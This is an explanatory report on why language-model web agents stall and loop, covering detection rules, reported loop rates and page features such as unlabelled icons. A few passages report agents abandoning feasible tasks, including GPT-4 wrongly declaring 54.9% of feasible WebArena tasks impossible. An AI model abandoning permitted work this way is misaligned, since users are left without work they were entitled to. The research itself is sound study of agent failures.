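# Interaction paralysis: why language-model web agents stall and loop

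## What is interaction paralysis, and how does a web agent come to a halt?

A web agent is a language model that operates websites on a user's behalf. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as changing the delivery address on an order, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it judges the task finished. Software around the model opens the browser, shows the model each page and carries out the actions the model proposes.

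Interaction paralysis is a failure in which a web agent keeps using steps or time without advancing its task, because it cannot work out what to do next. It may click the same unresponsive button twenty times, move back and forth between two pages, or write plan after plan and act on none of them. Researchers have not settled on a term for this, and also write of loops, infinite loops, action loops, deadlocks, unproductive repetition, stuck agents and, in work on software-writing agents, analysis paralysis.

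### The cycle of observing and acting

A web agent receives a description of the current page and chooses an action. The browser executes it, and the agent receives a description of whatever page results. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a set of self-hosted test websites, wrote this cycle down as a sequential decision process, and Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, adopted their formulation. In compact form, the agent is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions:

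$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid i,\, o_t,\, h_t)$$

Here $t$ is the step number, and $i$ is the intent, the user's request. The observation $o_t$ is what the agent receives of the page at step $t$. The history $h_t$ holds the earlier observations $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$. The policy $\pi$ is in practice the language model with its instructions, and $a_t$ is the action it outputs. The tilde means that the model samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs.

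The website has a state, $s_t$, which includes things that no page displays, such as the contents of a database. An action moves the site to a new state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, where $T$ stands for the site's program. The agent receives only a partial view of this new state, the observation $o_{t+1}$. A click that changed something out of view can therefore produce the same observation as a click that changed nothing.

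The history also contains less in practice than in the formula. A single page can run to many thousands of words, and Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *TimeWarp*, a benchmark that rebuilds websites in the designs of different eras, that several such pages can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, or confuse the model. Agents therefore commonly keep only the latest observation and their own earlier responses. Such an agent can read that it clicked a button at step 6, but it no longer has the page from step 6 to compare with the current one.

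### What the agent sees and what it can do

Developers show pages to agents in three main ways. The document object model, or DOM, is the browser's structured representation of every element on the page. The accessibility tree is a simplified outline of the DOM, made for assistive software such as screen readers. It lists each relevant element with its role (such as link or button), its text and its properties. A screenshot is an image of the page. Some systems combine the screenshot with the accessibility tree by drawing numbered boxes over the elements the agent can use.

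Each representation leaves something out. A screenshot does not show the options inside a closed dropdown menu, as Lù and colleagues note, and the DOM does not contain what a picture depicts. Developers also trim pages to reduce their length, which can remove an element the agent needs. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which presents a common testing framework for web agents, reports that an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and a full DOM can exceed a million.

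The actions resemble what a person does with a mouse and keyboard. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a project that generates training data for web agents, used nine: click, type, select from a list, scroll, press a key, wait, go back, visit an address, and finish. To click, an agent must match its intended target, such as "the search button", to a particular element or point on the screen, which researchers call grounding. An agent that reads the accessibility tree can identify the element by its number, but one that works from screenshots has to supply coordinates and can miss the target.

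BrowserGym also includes in each observation any error message from the last action. An agent that tries to click a search button hidden behind a list of suggestions gets an error and can correct itself. But clicking the wrong button raises no error if that button works.

### The harness and the step budget

The harness is the software around the model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides its work into six functions: turning raw feedback into observations, selecting what goes into the model's context, controlling retries and stopping, translating the model's output into operations, updating memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) limits the term to software that acts during the task, which excludes evaluation software that scores the run afterwards.

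Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the model's proposal from the executed action, since one call to the model may lead to several actions or to none. In one run in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), the agent's reasoning suggested scrolling, but the agent did not write the instruction in the required format, and the executed action was "None". An observer would have to check both the reasoning and the browser to see that the agent proposed something sensible but did nothing.

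A run ends when the agent declares the task finished, when the harness halts it, or when it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of actions allowed. BrowserGym's suggested limits for its interactive benchmarks are 10 steps for simple synthetic pages, 30 for WebArena and 50 for the longer office workflows. *COCOABENCH* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix browsing, vision and coding, allows 50 turns and 30 minutes. The amount of work in a step varies between systems, so twenty wasted steps in one may equal five in another. In *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026), filling in and submitting a whole form counts as one action, whereas other agents use a step for every field.

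### The forms a stall takes

Interaction paralysis is defined by an outcome (the agent makes no progress) and a cause (it cannot determine how to proceed). Both are harder to establish than they sound.

An agent can keep changing a page without getting closer to finishing its task. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes an agent that had to reduce a product's price by 10%. It calculated and entered the correct price, but instead of saving, it kept reducing the price again until step 30. An unchanged page doesn't prove that an agent has stalled either, because reading a long page can help it rule out an option.

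The best evidence of why an agent stalls is usually its written reasoning, which is not always available. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 4,018 trajectories (full records of runs) from software-repair agents in *The Danger of Overthinking*. OpenAI's o1 models did not reveal their reasoning, so the researchers had to rely on what agents visibly did.

The most obvious way an agent stalls is by repeating the same action. Tang and colleagues found agents clicking the same coordinates four or more times while the page stayed the same. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants took over when an agent was "stuck or looping", carried out a few corrective steps, and then let it continue. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the failures of agents working with long histories included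 both looping and losing track of the original objective.

An agent can also get stuck cycling between states, even if it never takes the same action twice in a row. The clearest recorded case comes from desktop software, in *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science programs. An agent had to open a file through an import window, but it alternated clicks between two neighbouring entries in the left-hand panel and never entered the right folder. The screen at step 49 was identical to the screen at step 45, and the window was still open when the budget ran out.

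Aimless scrolling and going back are looser versions of the same thing. Both actions are sensible in themselves, and going back can even be a sign that the agent has noticed a mistake. But in the runs Tang and colleagues examined, agents did these things instead of deciding what to look for. They returned to earlier pages again and again, or ended the run with five or more scrolls in a row.

Endless small adjustment is harder to spot, because every action differs a little from the one before. *COCOABENCH* calls this "exhaustion" and classes it as a kind of infinite loop. Its example is an agent working on a picture puzzle rather than a website. The agent had to read the clues from an image, and it used its entire budget cropping and re-reading tiny regions without starting on the solution.

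Cuadron and colleagues use the term analysis paralysis for agents that wrote increasingly elaborate plans, mostly did not carry them out and did not deal with the immediate error. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a more extreme case in robotics, a planner that never moves because, when choosing between two nearly equal routes, it always scores waiting as slightly better than committing to either. Web agents rarely freeze this completely, since most harnesses require an action at each step. The equivalent for a web agent would be a long deliberation that ends in "wait" or in an action the harness cannot execute.

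Giving up early is only partly a form of interaction paralysis, because the agent stops before it uses up its budget. But when the task was feasible and the agent stopped because it saw no way forward, the cause is the same. Cuadron and colleagues call it "premature disengagement" when an agent abandons a task based on its own predictions, without testing them. Instructions can produce the same behaviour. In the original WebArena experiments of 2023, the prompt told the model to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. When Zhou and colleagues removed the instruction, GPT-4's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 77.78% to 44.44%.

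### What is not paralysis

An obstacle that could stall an agent can instead lead it to a confident error. One agent in *COCOABENCH* was looking up citation counts for research papers when it reached a page checking whether the visitor was a robot. It mistook that page for the paper's record, found no citations there and answered zero without stalling.

An agent that refuses a task has chosen to stop. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on deliberately manipulative page designs, and some agents ended the task as a protective measure. Correctly reporting that a task cannot be done is also a good outcome, and WebArena includes impossible tasks to test for it.

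Slow progress is easy to mistake for paralysis, especially in a log that records only how the run ended. Of the 100 runs that Tang and colleagues sorted by outcome, eight used up their 30 steps while still making plausible progress. Some tasks also require repetition. In one WebArena task, the agent must copy every repository belonging to a company. It repeats much the same actions for each repository, and each round brings the task closer to completion.

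### A constructed example

In this invented example, an agent must export the March sales report as a spreadsheet. A fixed bar at the top of the page has a "Share" link and three small icons: a circular arrow that reloads the data, a funnel that filters it, and an arrow pointing into a tray, which exports it. The site's developers gave none of the icons a text label. The agent works from the accessibility tree, which lists the icons as unnamed buttons 41, 42 and 43. It can take at most 30 steps.

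| Step | What the agent sees | What it concludes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The heading "March sales", the first rows of a table, "Share", three nameless buttons | Nothing mentions exporting; the control may be further down | Scrolls down |
| 2 | The last rows of the table and the same top bar | Exporting may be part of sharing | Clicks "Share" |
| 3 | A box for sending the report by e-mail | This is the wrong function | Closes the box |
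| 4 | The same page as at step 2 | One of the nameless buttons may be the right one | Clicks button 41 |
| 5 | The same page again | The click did not register | Clicks button 41 |
| 6 | The same page again | The site may be slow to respond | Clicks button 41 |

The first four steps are reasonable exploration, and the stall begins at step 5. Button 41 reloaded the data every time, but this didn't advance the task, and the new data matched the old. Because the agent's observation would be the same if the click had missed, the agent assumes that it did and tries again. If it continues like this, the run ends at step 30 without the agent clicking button 43.

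Small changes at step 5 would put the run in a different category. If the agent had tried button 42 and then 43, it would have been making slow progress, since each click would have eliminated a candidate. Announcing that the export was complete would have been a confident error, and reporting that the site offers no export would have been giving up early. A screenshot would have shown the agent the arrow and the tray, but it would still have had to know what they mean. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) describes an agent that could not interpret the symbol for a heated car seat.

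## How is stalling counted, and how often does it happen?

A person reading the log of the sales-report example can see that the agent is stuck by step 6. Researchers measuring how often agents stall have hundreds or thousands of logs, so they write a rule that a program can apply or ask a language model to label the runs. Different rules pick out different runs, which accounts for much of the spread in the published rates.

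### Rules that compare actions

The simplest rule looks for the same action several times in a row. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, used it in tests that a network of government AI institutes ran together. They counted a "repetitive action" when an agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns. A tool call is an instruction to an outside program, and a web agent's clicks and scrolls work in much the same way. If $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, the rule flags step $t$ when

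$$a_t = a_{t-1} = a_{t-2}$$

This ignores what the action did. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, count a click loop only when the agent clicks the same coordinates four or more times and the page stays the same. Their other two patterns apply whether or not the page changed: three or more uses of "go back" in a run, and a run that ends with five or more scrolls.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a study of agents that repeat tool calls, dropped the requirement that the repetitions be consecutive. They count a step as a repeat if the agent has made the same call before and received the same result:

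$$(\kappa(a_t),\, o_{t+1}) = (\kappa(a_i),\, o_{i+1}) \quad \text{for some } i < t$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that follows action $a_t$, and $\kappa$ rewrites each call in a standard form so that formatting differences don't matter. A single repeat makes the whole run a "looping run". According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands, a platform for software-writing agents, has a stricter test that requires the same action to return the same observation four times in a row.

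Other rules search only the recent past. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, gives one that uses a hash, a short code computed from the action so that identical actions get identical codes. With $h$ for the hash and $W$ for the number of earlier steps to search, the rule flags step $t$ when

$$h(a_t) \in \{h(a_{t-W}), \dots, h(a_{t-1})\}$$

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts how many times an agent has taken the same action in the same state, because repeating an action can be useful once the state has changed. Its program identifies a state by a few selected fields, such as the agent's location, and leaves out the step number and the growing history, which change even in a loop. Similarly, a clock or a rotating advertisement on a web page can make every screenshot unique, in which case a rule that requires identical observations will never detect a loop.

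### Rules that compare words and meaning

Seah and colleagues also looked for "stagnant reasoning", using the Jaccard index. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two consecutive pieces of reasoning, the index is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words), and Seah and colleagues flagged anything above 0.75.

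An agent can also repeat itself in new words. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a "step loop" as repeating earlier steps without justification. Its software records the purpose of each step, then has a language model compare segments of the run in pairs. This is closer to what a human reader does, but it is slow. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate segments, and the loop check took about 85 seconds per run, longer than any of the other nine checks.

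### One run under six rules

In this invented run, an agent has to find the oldest review of a tent. The site first shows ten reviews with a "Load more" button below them. Its sorting menu is broken. The agent works from screenshots and chooses where to click using coordinates from 0 to 1000 in each direction.

| Step | Reasoning | Click | Page afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older reviews are further down, so I will load more. | (500, 900) | 20 reviews |
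| 2 | Older reviews are further down, so I will load more. | (500, 900) | 30 reviews |
| 3 | Older reviews are further down, so I will load more. | (500, 900) | 40 reviews |
| 4 | Sorting may be faster, so I will open the menu. | (310, 120) | 40 reviews |
| 5 | The menu did not open, so I will click it again. | (312, 121) | 40 reviews |
| 6 | Nothing happened; I should try the menu once more. | (309, 119) | 40 reviews |
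| 7 | The help page may explain sorting. | (900, 40) | Help panel |
| 8 | This does not cover sorting, so I will close it. | (950, 60) | 40 reviews |
| 9 | Perhaps I missed something in the help page. | (900, 40) | Help panel |
| 10 | There is nothing here on sorting, so I will go back. | (950, 60) | 40 reviews |

Most readers would say that the agent made progress until step 3, reasonably tried the menu at steps 4 and 5, and was stuck from about step 6. The rules give these results:

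| Rule | Steps flagged |
|---|---|
| Same action three times in a row | 3 |
| Same coordinates four times, page unchanged | none |
| Same action and same result as any earlier step | 9, 10 |
| Same action as one of the last five | 2, 3, 9, 10 |
| Reasoning overlap above 0.75 with the step before | 2, 3 |
| Three clicks in a row within 5 units of each other | 3, 6 |

Two of the rules flag only steps at which the agent was making progress. The reasoning at steps 5 and 6 expresses the same idea, but the two sentences share only three of their 17 distinct words, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.18. Chen and colleagues' rule does best here because it raises no false alarms, but it doesn't flag anything until step 9.

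### False alarms

Paging through results and loading more of a list both mean pressing the same button repeatedly. A rule can avoid flagging these actions as stalling by requiring that the page stay the same, but that doesn't help when the agent has to wait. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* points out that a deployment process on the code-hosting site GitLab can take several minutes to start, and the agent has to check its status before going on. An agent that checks five times and sees "pending" each time is acting correctly, but most of these rules would flag it.

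Seah and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to tell from a log whether an agent is stalling. Their example of repetitive action is an agent that entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. This looks like a move in a text game, where going north three times can take a player through three different rooms, and the example doesn't include the game's replies. Their example of stagnant reasoning is an agent that wrote at turns 71 and 72 that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. The agent had worked out what to do, but the instruction to give up had no effect.

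### Misses

A rule that counts only consecutive repetitions of the same action will miss any cycle, such as the MatToolBench agent's alternation between two folders. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, detects cycles by searching at least the last eight actions for repeating patterns. Eight actions can contain four rounds of a two-step cycle, but not two full rounds of a five-step cycle.

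*CANDID* also treats clicks as the same if they land within a set distance of each other, so it can detect an agent that keeps missing a button by slightly different amounts. Too large a distance, though, would count clicks on neighbouring days in a calendar as repetition. To reduce false alarms, *CANDID* intervenes only after the agent's own model has confirmed the loop from the screenshot and recent actions. However, a model that has already failed to detect that it is stuck may fail again when prompted to check.

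Rules that look for matches cannot detect an agent that endlessly makes small adjustments, like the *COCOABENCH* agent that spent 51 turns cropping a puzzle image. Detecting this requires judging whether the agent is making progress, so *COCOABENCH* had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the failed runs and assign categories. Its "infinite loop" category also includes loops caused by a broken tool.

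A failure can also fit more than one category. Another *COCOABENCH* agent had to compare drug trials across 47 papers. Its early findings dropped out of its context, so it kept refetching the same data until the run halted at turn 71. By most definitions this is a loop, but *COCOABENCH* presents it as an example of "tool result hallucination", the category for agents that act on invented results or a damaged memory.

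Labels from a language model can also be wrong. Bi and colleagues inserted known failures of ten kinds into 303 runs and gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 the list of kinds. The models identified the right kind in only 18 to 21% of cases, compared with 42 to 46% for the researchers' own structured method. Loops may be easier to recognise than the other nine kinds, but these results are a reason for caution about any rate based on automatic labels.

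### Reported rates

In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) measured stalling on websites as a share of failures. They used the figure to motivate a training method based on intermediate goals. The table lists their figure with the others.

| Study | What counted | Agent and tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Same coordinates clicked four or more times, page unchanged | BrowserForge-4B, 100 runs on live websites | 29% of runs |
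| Tang and colleagues | Three or more "go back" actions | The same 100 runs | 22% of runs |
| Tang and colleagues | Five or more scrolls at the end | The same 100 runs | 20% of runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Automatic label "get stuck midway" | Several models, 812 WebArena tasks | 42–49% of failures |
| Seah and colleagues | Same call three or more times in a row | Model E and Model F, cybersecurity exercises | 28.9% and 12.4% of runs |
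| Seah and colleagues | Reasoning overlap above 75% | Model E and Model F, cybersecurity exercises | 55.3% and 3.6% of runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Any repeated call with a repeated result | Qwen3-8B, 300 tool-use tasks | 29.0% of runs with full history, 57.3% with summarised history |
| *AI Planning Framework* | Action identical to the one before | GPT-4o-mini in two agent designs, 812 WebArena tasks | 21% and 19% of actions |

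### Rates per run

Tang and colleagues, writing in August 2026, give the most detailed figures for live websites. They sampled 100 runs of BrowserForge-4B, a small model they trained, and put each run in one category. The runs came from Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites. Of the 100, 71 runs fell into the three repetition patterns. In nine, the agent met an access barrier, such as a test to prove that the visitor is human. Eight ran out of steps without any of these patterns, one contained no action, and 11 ended properly with an answer or a "finish" action.

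Tang and colleagues treat those 11 as the only successes, yet they also report that the same model completed 33.33% of the 300 tasks. The difference is too large to be due to chance. A random sample from 300 runs with 100 successes would contain about 33 successes, give or take four. Tang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

One possible reason is that the two figures measure different things. The 33.33% comes from WebJudge-7B, an automatic judge of whether the agent did the task. It could pass an agent that reached the right page and then kept scrolling without reporting that it had finished, but the error analysis would count that run as a scroll pattern. The order of the checks could also matter. Tang and colleagues assigned categories by a "priority rule" but don't give the order. If the program checked for loops before completion, a run in which the agent went back three times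 and then succeeded would count as a back loop. An agent can use "go back" three times without being stuck, for example by opening three products in turn and returning to the list after each.

If the sample was representative, some of the 71 runs with a repetition pattern must have succeeded. About 22 successes would fall outside the 11 clean endings. None of these can be among the nine blocked runs, which the judge counts as failures, or the run without actions, and at most eight can be among the runs that ran out of steps. That leaves at least 14 among the 71. The 71% is therefore better read as the share of runs with a repetition pattern than as the share that failed because of one.

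The individual figures may also be too low, because a run with more than one pattern, such as a click loop and a scroll pattern, appears in only one row. For instance, more than 22% of runs could have at least three "go back" actions.

### Rates per failure

Wang and colleagues automatically analyzed failures across WebArena's full set of tasks and found that in 42 to 49% of them, the agent got stuck midway, which they describe as entering "non-productive action loops". The share fell in this range for open models before and after training on demonstrations, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They take this consistency as a sign of a structural weakness that extra capability does not remove.

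That conclusion doesn't follow from a share of failures. If $q$ is the share of tasks an agent completes and $f$ is the share of its failures that are stalls, the share of all its runs that end in a stall is

$$f\,(1 - q)$$

Two agents can stall at different rates even when stalls make up the same share of their failures. If that share is 45%, an agent that completes 20% of its tasks stalls in 36% of its runs, while one that completes 80% stalls in 9%.

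In the introduction to the same study, Wang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in nearly 50% of all its trajectories on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Stalls could account for about half of all runs and also about half of all failures only if the model failed almost every task. The two figures come from different task sets, so they don't contradict each other, but they aren't interchangeable. The share of failures is better documented because Wang and colleagues state which tasks and models it covers.

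*COCOABENCH* gives only an upper limit for loops, which made up less than 17% of the labels its judge assigned to just over 700 failed runs by six models. The 17% covers all problems with tools and execution, including infinite loops, robot checks that the agent misread, and the hallucination category. One run could receive several labels, and the judge had instructions to include a category when in doubt. It also worked from text logs without screenshots, which makes it hard to tell whether a click changed the page.

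This is very different from the 42 to 49% on WebArena, but the tasks also differ. *COCOABENCH* agents can write code as well as browse, and more than half of the labels concerned reasoning and planning. An agent can fail in these areas without stalling, for example by computing a wrong answer and submitting it.

### Rates per action

*AI Planning Framework* measures repetition within a run. It compared an agent that chooses one step at a time with one that writes a full plan first, and gave each a "repetitiveness rate":

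$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{r_j}{n_j}$$

$N$ is the number of tasks, $n_j$ the number of actions in task $j$, and $r_j$ the number of those actions that are identical to the one before. Because the formula subtracts the repeated share from 1, a higher "repetitiveness rate" means less repetition. The step-by-step agent scored 79% and the planning agent 81%, so 21% and 19% of their actions were repeats, although the name suggests about four in five. The study contradicts its own definition at one point by linking a "high Repetitiveness Rate" to agents that keep issuing the same failing command.

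The definition has other problems. According to the study, an agent that repeats all its steps scores 0.5. That is true if it performs every action exactly twice, but an agent that performs one action ten times has nine repeats in ten actions and scores 0.1. In the worked example, an agent clicks a filter at steps 5 and 6 of a six-step run, and the study counts two repeats, for a score of about 0.66. Under the study's definition, only the second click is a repeat, so the score should be 0.83. The accompanying table, however, shows that the agent planned the second click but went back instead, so it repeated nothing.

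It isn't clear how much these slips affect the results. The harness has a clearer effect, because it stopped a run once the agent had repeated an action more than three times on the same observation. An agent that would have clicked a dead button for its remaining 20 steps added only a few repeats before the run ended. The 21% and 19% probably understate how much the agents would have repeated themselves if the harness hadn't stopped them. The invented tent run would score 80%, close to both agents, and its only two repeats are the useful clicks on "Load more".

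### Does a loop mean that the run will fail?

Agents tend to fail more often in runs where they loop. Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without loops for six models whose histories the software had summarised to save space. On average, 59.5% of the runs with loops failed, against 33.4% of those without. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. But hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, also failed 68% of its runs without loops.

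An agent can loop more and still do better. In the joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues tested two models, E and F, on hacking exercises that the models solved with a command line and Python. Model E looped more by both of their rules, yet it tended to solve more of the exercises. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random a model's output is), it solved about 68% of the easier set, compared with 57% for Model F. The loop counts come from runs at the default temperature of 0.7. Model E's logs contain more repetition partly because it rarely stopped. On the harder set, it used up its full allowance of text in about 81% of its failed runs. Model F explicitly gave up in roughly 40% of its failures, which left it less time to repeat itself.

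Varied actions do not guarantee progress either. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of different tool calls rose by 141.7% and its average score fell by 39.1%. Such a change could reduce the count of repeated actions while making the agent worse at its task.

### Stronger models

BrowserForge-4B is far from the best agent on Online-Mind2Web. Tang and colleagues list 61.3% for OpenAI's Operator, 69.0% for a Gemini computer-use agent and 78.7% for an agent called Navigator. These scores measure only task completion, so they give only an upper limit on how often stalling causes failure, which for Navigator is 21.3% of tasks.

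In *COCOABENCH*, problems with tools and execution made up 11% of the labels for GPT-5.4 and 15% for the weaker Kimi K2.5, which was also more likely to fall into infinite loops when a tool returned something unexpected. This is consistent with better models stalling less, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the second-highest success rate of the six models and the largest share of tool and execution problems, at 20%. None of these studies counted stalls on websites for a frontier model from the second half of 2026.

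### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging the rates in the table would be meaningless, because some are fractions of runs, others of failures or actions. Converting one into another takes figures that the studies mostly don't give, such as each model's success rate in the same set of runs.

Even rates per run depend on how long the runs are. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 1% chance of starting a repetition that the rule will flag. The chance of at least one flag in a run of $n$ steps is

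$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This comes to about 10% for a run of 10 steps, 26% for 30 steps and 39% for 50 steps, even though the agent behaves identically in all three cases. Runs in the joint testing exercise could be much longer than the 30 steps that Tang and colleagues allowed, and failed runs averaged 133 messages.

The tasks and tools also differ. An agent that types commands usually gets an explicit result or error message, so a repeated call with the same result is easy to recognise in the log. A web agent may get only a screenshot that looks the same as the last one. The rates from Seah and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues therefore show that models repeat themselves in general tool use, but do not estimate how often web agents do.

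Comparing two agents fairly requires the same tasks, the same budget and the same rule for counting stalls in their logs. Seah and colleagues compared Models E and F this way, but the size of the difference still depended on the rule. Model E stalled a little over twice as often as Model F under the rule that counts repeated calls, and about 15 times as often under the rule that counts repeated reasoning.

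## Which features of a page leave an agent unable to proceed?

Counting repetitions does not identify what the agent was stuck on. In *WEBSIGHT*, Bhathal and Gupta (2025) identified this by hand for one agent, which works only from screenshots. One language model plans the task, a second chooses each step, a third turns the step into a click or keystroke, and a fourth checks the result. The agent failed 16 of 50 tasks on live websites, and 15 of these failures were infinite loops that ran until a ten-minute limit. Bhathal and Gupta attributed five loops to planning, seven to the choice of step, and three to the third model, which missed small buttons or failed to interpret icons and then repeatedly did nothing.

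Perception therefore caused a fifth of this agent's loops, although with only 15 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. To save money, Bhathal and Gupta also used a weak model, GPT-4.1-mini, for planning and choosing steps. With better models, the agent might have looped less often, and perception might have caused a larger share of the remaining loops.

An agent can recover from a perceptual error without stalling if the next page reveals the mistake. An agent that clicks "Returns" instead of "Orders", for example, can tell from the new page's heading that it clicked the wrong link. Recovery is harder when the page stays the same, as it did after each click on the reload button in the sales-report example, because the next observation contains no hint of what went wrong.

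Agents often take actions that have no effect. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) ran agents on 104 live web tasks and found that 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions left the DOM unchanged. Runs averaged between 7 and 12 actions, so a typical run contained two to four such actions. Only 10.4% of failures involved repeating one action more than three times, which suggests that agents usually try something else before repeating an action that many times.

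### Icons without text

To use an icon that has no text, an agent must know what the symbol means or find out. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on 226 tasks in purpose-built web applications, including imitations of business software such as Salesforce and SAP. Agents frequently failed to identify the right icon or menu item when this took prior knowledge or exploration, such as hovering over the controls. They had the most trouble with unpopular applications. The error analysis gives examples of each problem but no counts.

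Other researchers measure icon recognition separately, with a test called ScreenSpot-Pro. The model receives a screenshot of professional software and an instruction, and must locate the right control. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) reports that training raised a model's accuracy from 41.2% to 72.0% on text targets, but only from 16.2% to 32.9% on icons. The largest model in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), however, located 90.2% of the icons, while the smallest, with 9 billion parameters, located 55.0%. Icons are therefore a much smaller obstacle for the best models than for small ones. Each test item takes a single click, so the scores don't show how often agents stall because they fail to recognise an icon.

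Hovering can reveal an icon's name, but the agent has to notice what changed. In an example from *LiveEvalBench* (2026), an agent had to check whether an "Add Segment" button changed appearance under the mouse pointer. It hovered, looked at a screenshot, saw no clear difference and did the same again. It had not taken a screenshot of the button before hovering, so it had nothing to compare the later ones with.

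An agent that reads the accessibility tree doesn't have to interpret the picture, but it depends on the developer to supply a label. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports how often these labels are present in Android screens used to train agents. In the 2024 collection, 62.75% of tappable graphics without text had a description. For input controls such as text fields and checkboxes, the figure was only 27.21%, or 30.99% when hint text counted as a name. These are lower limits on the share of controls with a usable name, because a screen reader can also take names from elsewhere, such as a neighbouring label.

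The people who recorded the training tasks also tended to tap labelled icons. About 70% of the icons they tapped had descriptions, compared with 61% of the other icons on the same screens. An agent tested on those tasks will therefore need to tap unlabelled icons less often than their share of the icons on screen would suggest.

Websites have similar gaps. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports that in a survey of home pages, 30.6% had empty buttons, 46.3% had empty links and 51% had missing form labels. These figures count pages with at least one such defect, which may be in a control that an agent never needs. But a single nameless button can leave an agent unable to proceed, as in the sales-report example.

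### Controls that are small, covered or off-screen

Small targets leave little room for error. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, a square control that takes up 0.01% of the image is about 14 pixels wide. *Seg2Click* (2026) compared models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters on ScreenSpot-Pro. The larger model's advantage was 13.90 percentage points for targets covering at most 0.01% of the screenshot, but only 4.62 points for those covering more than 0.1%.

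Cristescu and colleagues found that agents had particular difficulty with calendars. Some clicked the right day number in the wrong month, which selects a wrong date that the agent can see and correct. Others clicked the white space beside a date, which selects nothing and leaves the calendar unchanged.

The same tasks also became harder on a larger screen. At 1024 × 768 pixels, Claude Computer Use 4.0 completed 89.0% of the simple tasks and OpenAI's computer-use model completed 91.2%. At 4K resolution, they completed 37.5% and 35.3%. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents predicting the wrong positions more often, but don't report how many of the additional failures were stalls.

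*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* gives further examples, drawing on 221 Reddit posts and interviews with 14 users. One interviewee drew grid lines over an image of the interface to help the agent aim, but the agent often got one coordinate right and the other wrong. Another noticed that accuracy fell as buttons got smaller. The study can't show how common these problems are, because it selected posts about things going wrong and relied on interviewees' memories.

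An agent can fail to click a covered control even if it knows exactly where the control is. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) points out that dialogs and overlays often stack several clickable elements on top of each other. If an agent sends a mouse click to a button underneath, the upper layer receives the click. The button may still be in the DOM, so the agent's observation can suggest that the click should have worked.

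Part of a control can be inactive even when nothing covers it. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) describes a program that tests for this on 154 pages of two web applications. The program clicks nine points inside each element's rectangle and one just outside each edge. It labels an element "dead" if none of the inner clicks has an effect, and it also records elements with at least 10% of their area inactive. An agent could click inside such an element's rectangle, which a standard test of clicking accuracy would count as correct, and still get no response.

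Off-screen controls cause a different kind of repetition. Cristescu and colleagues observed agents that needed content further up the page but only tried scrolling down. Once the agent reaches the bottom, scrolling down again has no effect, and nothing on the screen indicates that it should scroll up.

### Controls that do not look clickable in the code

HTML has standard elements for buttons and links, which software can easily recognise. But a developer can also write a script that makes a generic container, called a div, respond to clicks, and may not add a label that identifies it as a button. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) notes that, as a result, neither an element's type nor the accessibility tree always shows what the element does.

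Security scanners have the same problem, because they must find everything a visitor could click. *SpiderSapien* (2026) describes weaknesses in two common methods. Checking a list of standard element types misses custom ones, and searching for event listeners, the scripts that wait for a click, can fail to match a listener to the right element. *SpiderSapien* uses other clues, such as whether the mouse pointer changes over the element. If a web agent's software misses a control, the agent may never learn that it exists and can spend its remaining steps searching for an alternative.

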